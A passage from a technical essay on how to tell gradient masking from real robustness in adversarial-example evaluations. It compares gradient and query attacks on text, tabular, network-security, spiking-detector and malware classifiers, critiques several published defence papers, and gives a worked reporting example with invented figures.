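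The estimate ranks "decent" far above "fine", but only "fine" causes an error. An attack that tries only the top-ranked word therefore fails, while a search that tries both succeeds after two queries. The gradient is still correct, since a step of 0.01 towards "decent" raises the margin by 0.0199, close to the predicted 0.02. The estimate is wrong for the whole swap because the term $-a^2$, which is negligible over a tiny step, then lowers the margin by 4.

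PGD on the embeddings has a different problem, which is that it can find errors at points that match no word. Halfway between "good" and "decent", at (1, 0), the margin is 0.5, so the model makes an error there, but no word has that embedding. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which proposes a way to evaluate attacks on text, notes that altered embeddings need not correspond to valid words. Some attacks therefore move to the closest word. Here the closest words are "good" and "decent", and the model classifies both correctly.

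A fairer gradient attack would use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then query the model on every word in the shortlist. If a longer shortlist makes this attack as successful as the search attack, the rough estimate was the main problem.

### Security classifiers in the CARE comparison

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, compared six gradient attacks with six gradient-free ones on classifiers that detect malicious network traffic from 80 features. Eight of the attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The other four, which tend to change only a few features, had an $\ell_1$ budget of 1. For each budget, the table gives the highest success rate among the gradient attacks and among the gradient-free ones.

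| Classifier | Gradient, $\ell_\infty$ | Gradient-free, $\ell_\infty$ | Gradient, $\ell_1$ | Gradient-free, $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 99.5% | 86.0% | 98.7% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 68.4% |
| Logistic regression | 6.2% | 5.9% | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% | 2.6% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | none | 37.7% | none | 97.9% |

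On the four deep networks tested, the best gradient attack beat the best gradient-free attack by 9 to 14 points under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and by more under the $\ell_1$ budget. Gradient-free attacks are therefore not always stronger on security data.

On logistic regression, PGD succeeded on 6.2% of the inputs and HopSkipJump on 39.8%, but these rates are not directly comparable because the attacks had different budgets. HopSkipJump had the $\ell_1$ budget, which lets an attacker move a single feature by 1, twenty times as far as PGD could. The best gradient attack with that budget succeeded on 98.4%. Masking is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the margin of a logistic regression is a linear function of its inputs, so its gradient is exact over any distance.

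Tree-based models such as random forests have no useful gradients because their output is constant within regions of the input space and jumps at the boundaries. HopSkipJump succeeded on at least 96% of inputs for every tree model and every ensemble that included trees. There was no gradient attack to compare it with, so these results measure how vulnerable the models are but do not test for masked gradients.

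### Gradient and search attacks on tabular models

Records in a table often have to satisfy rules. In a data set of web addresses, for example, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, compared two attacks that take such rules into account:

- CAPGD is a gradient attack similar to APGD. It subtracts a penalty from the loss when a record breaks a rule. After each step, it also recalculates any feature that the rules define in terms of other features.
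- MOEVA is a genetic search. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model with a small, valid change.

They tested five types of undefended neural network on four data sets, with an $\ell_2$ attack budget of 0.5. They attacked only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. These are six of the 20 results, given as the accuracy remaining after each attack. The combined attack runs MOEVA on the records that CAPGD fails to break, so the drop from CAPGD's accuracy to the combined accuracy is roughly the share of records that only MOEVA broke.

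| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | Combined | Search-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.1 points |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 54.3 |
| Phishing addresses, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 14.6 |
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 2.0 |
| Intensive-care patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 4.9 |
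| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 0.2 |

The gradient attack, CAPGD, left lower accuracy than the search attack, MOEVA, on ten of the 20 models. MOEVA left lower accuracy on eight, and the two tied on the other two. Across all the models, Simonetto and colleagues counted 477 records that only CAPGD broke and 953 that only MOEVA broke. On 16 models, the share of records that only MOEVA broke was above 0.2 percentage points, the level at which AutoAttack prints its warning. None of these models had an added defence, so a threshold chosen for images would raise far too many false alarms here.

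The botnet data had 360 rules for valid records, and none of CAPGD's attacks succeeded on any of the five models. Simonetto and colleagues counted an invalid record as a failed attack, so the 96.1% for TabNet could mean that CAPGD never fooled the model, or that it fooled the model only with invalid records.

The loan data results show how much a gradient attack's success depends on how it handles rules. An earlier gradient attack, CPGD, left the VIME model's accuracy unchanged at 67.0%, 43 points higher than the search did. CAPGD used the same model, and therefore the same gradients, but reduced accuracy to 2.6%, more than 21 points lower than the search did. Without the recalculation after each step, CAPGD reduced accuracy only to 17.9%.

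The two attacks also had unequal resources. CAPGD took ten steps from each of two starting points, while MOEVA generated 100 new candidates in each of 100 rounds. Raising CAPGD to 100 steps lowered the combined accuracy by at most 3.5 points. That figure may understate the benefit to CAPGD, because MOEVA had already broken many of the records that the extra steps could have broken.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) tested more than 200 tabular models with the combined attack, so its results don't show the gap between gradient and query attacks.

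### A tabular model whose gradients deserve suspicion

Validity rules do not explain every case in which search beats a gradient attack on tabular data. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on TabICL, a pre-trained model that receives labelled example records along with the record it has to classify. On the phishing data, its accuracy was 96.7% without an attack, 82.9% under CAPGD and 20.2% under the combined attack. The search therefore made the model misclassify almost 63% of the phishing records after the gradient attack had failed on them.

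A transfer attack suggests that the rules were not the main obstacle. Djilani and colleagues tested TabICL on the altered records that the combined attack had made for RLN, an ordinary neural network. TabICL's accuracy fell to 17.5%, lower than under the direct attack. CAPGD alone had achieved about 99% of the combined attack's reduction in accuracy on RLN. A gradient attack under the same rules can therefore produce valid records that fool TabICL, but it found few of them when it followed TabICL's own gradients.

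This pattern points to uninformative gradients, although an unsuitable loss could also cause it. TabPFNv2, a similar model, did not show it. The direct gradient attack, CAPGD, was stronger there, reducing accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 63.0% on the records transferred from RLN.

### What a search win implies for language models

Papers on text attacks disagree about whether gradient attacks or query attacks are stronger. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) argues that earlier attacks performed poorly because most only queried the model. Its gradient attack reduced one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024), which proposes an attack based on random sampling, describes many gradient methods borrowed from computer vision as "not effective enough". Each paper favours the kind of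 attack it introduces, and both concern classifiers, so neither shows which kind is stronger against large language models that generate text.

By the subset argument, a search attack that outperforms a gradient attack on a language model still shows that the gradient attack overestimated robustness. But it is only weak evidence of masking unless gradient attacks normally outperform search attacks on similar models.

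The tabular results give a rough idea of how much weaker the evidence becomes. In the earlier hypothetical example, the query attack won against 3% of the defences with sound gradients, and 97% of its wins were against defences with masked gradients. One search won on eight of 20 undefended tabular models. If the query attack won against defences with sound gradients at that rate, 40%, the share of its wins that came from masked gradients would fall to 69%.

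When a gradient attack beats a query attack, the result is more reassuring for text than for images, because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of each swap in a text, but it still doesn't rule out masking.

### Comparing the gap with an undefended model

An evaluator can use an undefended version of the model to see how large a gap between the two attacks to expect from the inputs alone. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking such a model to check that an attack works. The evaluator can extend this check by running the gradient attack and the search on both versions, with the same inputs, rules and settings. For each version, the paired table gives the share of the search's successes that the gradient attack missed.

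These invented results are for 1,000 records:

| Model | Broken by search | Of these, missed by gradient attack | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| With defence A | 400 | 110 | 27.5% |
| With defence B | 400 | 300 | 75% |

With defence A, the gradient attack misses about the same share as without a defence. The difference of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2.7 points, so the limits on the attacker's changes are enough to explain the gap. With defence B, the share triples, which suggests the defence has made the gradients less useful. The evaluator should then look for the responsible component and repair the attack.

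The raw counts would be misleading. Defence A has fewer search-only successes than the undefended model (110 compared with 200), but only because the search breaks fewer records overall.

The undefended version should keep the same vocabulary, features and rules, and lack only the defence. For adversarial training, that means the same network trained on ordinary data. Simonetto and colleagues trained such pairs but reported the adversarially trained models only under the combination of CAPGD and MOEVA. Adversarial training raised RLN's accuracy on the loan data under this combined attack from 0.0% to 63.0%, but without separate results for each attack, readers can't compare the gap between CAPGD and MOEVA with and without the defence.

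The control can mislead in both directions. A defence may remove the easiest adversarial examples and leave only those that need several swaps at once, for which a linear estimate is less accurate. The share missed would then rise without any masking. Comparing only the records that the search broke on both versions reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The undefended model may also have useless gradients, like the ballot classifiers with saturated outputs. Both versions would then show a large gap, and an evaluator would wrongly attribute it to the inputs.

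A second test, which doesn't need another model, lets the gradient attack change the embeddings or features freely within the same distance, even if the result is not a real sentence or a valid record. In the word example, the attack could stop halfway between "good" and "decent", where the model makes an error. If the attack now succeeds on most of the inputs it missed before, its gradients were useful and the limits on the input were the obstacle. If it still fails, masked gradients become a more likely explanation. Successes on invalid inputs don't count when measuring robust accuracy.

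## Judging a published robustness claim

Papers that propose a defence often deny gradient masking in a sentence or two. Readers usually have to check the details of the attack settings and the table notes to see whether the experiments support the denial.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Which system did each attack target? If the researchers built adversarial examples on the undefended network and then showed them to the defence, they ran a transfer attack, whatever they call it.
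- Did the gradient attack handle every component? The paper should list each step that rounds values, switches between cases, makes random choices or runs a loop, and explain how the attack computed gradients through it.
- Which query attacks did the researchers run? At least one should be decision-based, because a defence can distort its scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that deliberately shapes the gradient information an attacker can extract by querying. If a score-based attack fails on such a model, that says little about the true gradients.
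- Did both attacks have the same perturbation budget, inputs and definition of success?
- Did the query attack work on an undefended model?
- Would more steps or queries have broken more inputs?
- Are the results paired by input, or does the paper give only overall accuracies?
- Can someone else rerun the evaluation? Carlini and colleagues ask for code and trained models. They note that the researchers who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

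Checking which model was attacked casts doubt on one older claim. In *REGroup*, Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020) replaced a network's final decision with a vote among classifiers that read its internal layers. On ImageNet, this defence kept 48% accuracy under PGD and 71% under SPSA, a query attack, and they concluded that it does not mask gradients. However, their tables include only images on which an attack had already succeeded, and the plain network's accuracy on those images is 0%. This implies that they built the adversarial examples on the plain network. If so, neither attack used the defence's gradients or outputs, and comparing the two results gives no information about masking.

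Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) ran no query attack in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*. They offered three checks as evidence against masking: transfer attacks did worse than white-box attacks, iterative attacks did better than single-step ones, and accuracy fell as the attack budget grew. Their defence trains on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, a known cause of masking. The Inception v3 network from 2017, also trained on single-step examples, would have passed the first two checks despite its masked gradients.

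### A spiking object detector

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) deny masking to defend a claim about an unusual failure rather than a claim of robustness. They argue that the failure is a property of their model, not an artefact of poor gradients. The model, EMS-YOLO, finds objects in photographs using a spiking neural network, whose units send a pulse when an internal value called the membrane potential passes a threshold. The pulse has no useful derivative, so researchers train and attack such networks with a smooth substitute, much as in BPDA.

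The attack lowered the sum of the detector's confidences, which normally makes its detections disappear. On EMS-YOLO, ten steps of PGD left most detections in place but made nearly all of them wrong. The table gives the share of detections removed and the relative loss in mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for object detectors.

| Attack | Budget | Detections removed | Accuracy lost |
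|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

At 8/255, an attacker could reuse the changes found at 2/255 and remove at least 75.4% of the detections, but PGD removed only 29.0%. PGD did not directly minimise the number of detections, but a reversal this large suggests that it searched badly at 8/255. Its step size grew with the budget, so it may have overshot, or the gradients may have been misleading. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also reports that APGD's results on one network did not change steadily with the budget, and discusses this as part of its gradient-masking problem.

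Kang and Baek give three reasons for thinking that the gradients are informative:

- Transfer attacks had little effect. The main text reports them only as accuracy lost minus detections removed, and leaves the complete results to a supplement. Attacks transferred to EMS-YOLO scored −13 or lower. A score of −13 could mean that the detector lost 5% of its accuracy and 18% of its detections, or 80% and 93%. Even if the transfer attacks did fail, the source models may simply have been too different.
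- A modified attack that also disturbs the membrane potentials worked better on EMS-YOLO but not on three other spiking detectors. The improvement was 2.4 points, or about 0.013 mAP, while the mAP without an attack varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Two of the other detectors had already lost over 95% of their accuracy at half the budget, which left little room for improvement.
- More steps removed more detections. This suggests that the gradients are useful over a long search, but also that ten steps were too few.

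Kang and Baek show that the failure exists by finding permitted changes that leave most detections in place but make almost all of them wrong. These examples are valid regardless of gradient quality. The drop in mAP from 0.528 to 0.042 also makes completely useless gradients unlikely. Partly misleading gradients might still explain why PGD removed fewer detections as its budget grew, so the choice of substitute gradient matters. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training substitute can make attacks ineffective, and tries several substitutes instead. Kang and Baek say their controls rule out the type of substitute as an explanation.

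The paper leaves query attacks to future work, though one would be the most useful experiment to add. Square Attack could minimise the same sum of confidences on EMS-YOLO and on YOLOv3-tiny, the paper's ordinary comparison detector, using the same images and budget for both. Because mAP is not defined for a single image, the evaluator would compare the final losses image by image. If Square Attack reached a lower loss than APGD on many images for EMS-YOLO but on few for YOLOv3-tiny, misleading gradients would be the likely cause. The experiment is feasible, since the 2025 study of sparse spiking networks ran Square Attack on its own models.

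### A malware detector that rounds its inputs

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, did run query attacks. Their detector classifies Windows programs from 2,381 features. It estimates its own uncertainty by running the network ten times with random parts switched off (dropout). When it is uncertain, it rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier that uses other properties of the file. These are the attacks' success rates:

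| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, budget 0.3 | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps, budget 0.1 | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| AutoPGD | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| PGD that respects the file format | 74.8% | 35.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | no result | 31.5% |
| Square Attack, up to 5,000 queries | no result | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump, up to 3,000 queries | no result | 18.7% |

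Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the consistent results indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". The query attacks did succeed less often than the gradient attacks, as they should on a model with sound gradients. But they report no query-attack results for the undefended network. If Square Attack succeeded on only 30% of files there, its 24.3% success rate on the defended network would be weak evidence of robustness.

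The query attacks would probably also have succeeded more often with a higher query limit. Square Attack used 2,847 queries on average. That average must cover only the successful attempts, because the 75.7% that failed would alone have brought an average over all attempts to at least 3,785. At least 14% of the successes must therefore have come in the second half of the permitted queries. For HopSkipJump, the same calculation gives at least 28%. The random dropout also hinders both attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack to change square patches of an image, but Chaudhary and Doppalpudi do not explain how they adapted it to a list of file features.

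Chaudhary and Doppalpudi only partly explain how their attacks handle rounding. They list a straight-through estimator among their checks against masking. It passes gradients through the rounding step by treating rounding as if it left each value unchanged. They describe using it in the BPDA attack, together with an average over ten dropout draws, but do not say whether the five ordinary gradient attacks used it. Those attacks succeeded on 31% to 37% of files, so they probably had some usable gradient, either from the same estimator or from the undefended network.

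The paper describes the BPDA attack as its strongest adaptive attempt, but the attack did worse than three of the five ordinary ones. An attack adapted to a defence should do at least as well as one that is not, if both have the same budget and enough steps. The BPDA attack was limited to 50 queries, so it took only five steps if each dropout draw counted as a query.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also attribute their defence's performance against the Carlini–Wagner attack to "gradient disruption" caused by the rounding. Such disruption would be gradient masking, so this explanation does not help rule masking out. The defence reduced this attack's success by 49%, the smallest relative reduction among the five attacks.

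The evidence supports only a narrower claim: the defence roughly halved the success rate of the gradient attacks they ran, and at least one attack still succeeded on 37.2% of files. How much of the improvement is real remains unknown. The most useful experiment would test rounding alone, which cut the average success rate from 72.3% to 44.5% in their component tests. An evaluator could attack that version using the straight-through estimator, with the dropout draws held constant and the same budget as on the undefended network, and add steps until the success rate levels off. If the rate returned to about 72%, masked gradients would account for most of rounding's apparent benefit.

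### What a checklist is good for

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences, such as adversarial training with PGD, do not. They tell readers not to follow the list mindlessly, and would still want other researchers to re-test defences even if every defence paper reported all the recommended tests.

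Carlini and colleagues have a better case than the researchers who treat a passed check as proof. A defence with injected noise reportedly passed the usual five checks, yet its apparent gain disappeared once attackers averaged their gradients. Among the researchers who rely on such checks, Tiwari and colleagues cite the checklist when they present their falling accuracy as a good sign, Naseer and colleagues say their three checks show no reliance on obfuscated gradients, and *DRIFT* offers its slope comparison as a way to rule out masking.

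Failing a check is much stronger evidence that a defence masks its gradients than passing is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose half of all defences mask their gradients, and a check flags 60% of those and 5% of the others. A flagged defence then has a 92% chance of masking its gradients, while one that passes still has a 30% chance. Passing several checks lowers the probability further, but by less than if the checks were independent, because the same weak attack can let a defence pass several of them.

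A checklist is still a good way to find mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. The checklist also gives authors and reviewers a common list of experiments to discuss, and an author who skips one can explain why it does not apply. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their test, which plants adversarial examples, to a unit test. This test can show that an attack works, but not that the researchers ran it with the right settings in the actual evaluation.

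### Reporting the result

Careful researchers report where their claim is weaker. Räber and colleagues defend the compression model CRDR as genuinely robust, but add that at a budget of 16/255, an attack with substitute gradients sometimes beat PGD with the true gradients. They suggest that masking increases at that budget.

The table below shows the invented suspect case after its repair, with two runs of the gradient attack combined. We assume that the second run broke three of the nine images that only the query attack had broken before.

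| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, any wrong label, attacker knows the full defence |
| Test inputs | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all classified correctly without an attack |
| Defence components | One rounding layer, with BPDA in the backward pass; no random choices |
| Gradient attack | APGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR, two runs from different starts; doubling the steps broke no more images |
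| Query attacks | Square Attack (20,000 queries, logits) and HopSkipJump (25,000 queries); doubling the queries broke no more images |
| Query attacks on the undefended model | 1,000 of 1,000 images broken |
| Accuracy under the gradient attack | 57.2% |
| Accuracy under the query attacks | 67.0% |
| Paired results | 324 images broken by both, 104 by the gradient attack only, 6 by the query attacks only, 566 by neither |
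| Accuracy under the best attack for each image | 56.6% |
| Earlier attacks that failed | PGD without BPDA left 80.0% |

A paragraph in the paper could then read:

On 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is at most 56.6%, with a sampling error of about 3 points. Our first gradient attack left robust accuracy at 80.0% because it could not follow gradients through the rounding layer. With BPDA, the gradient attack broke 428 images. The query attacks broke 330, including 6 that the gradient attack missed. On the undefended model, the query attacks broke every image. We found no remaining sign of gradient masking, but we cannot rule it out, and a stronger attack may lower the accuracy further.
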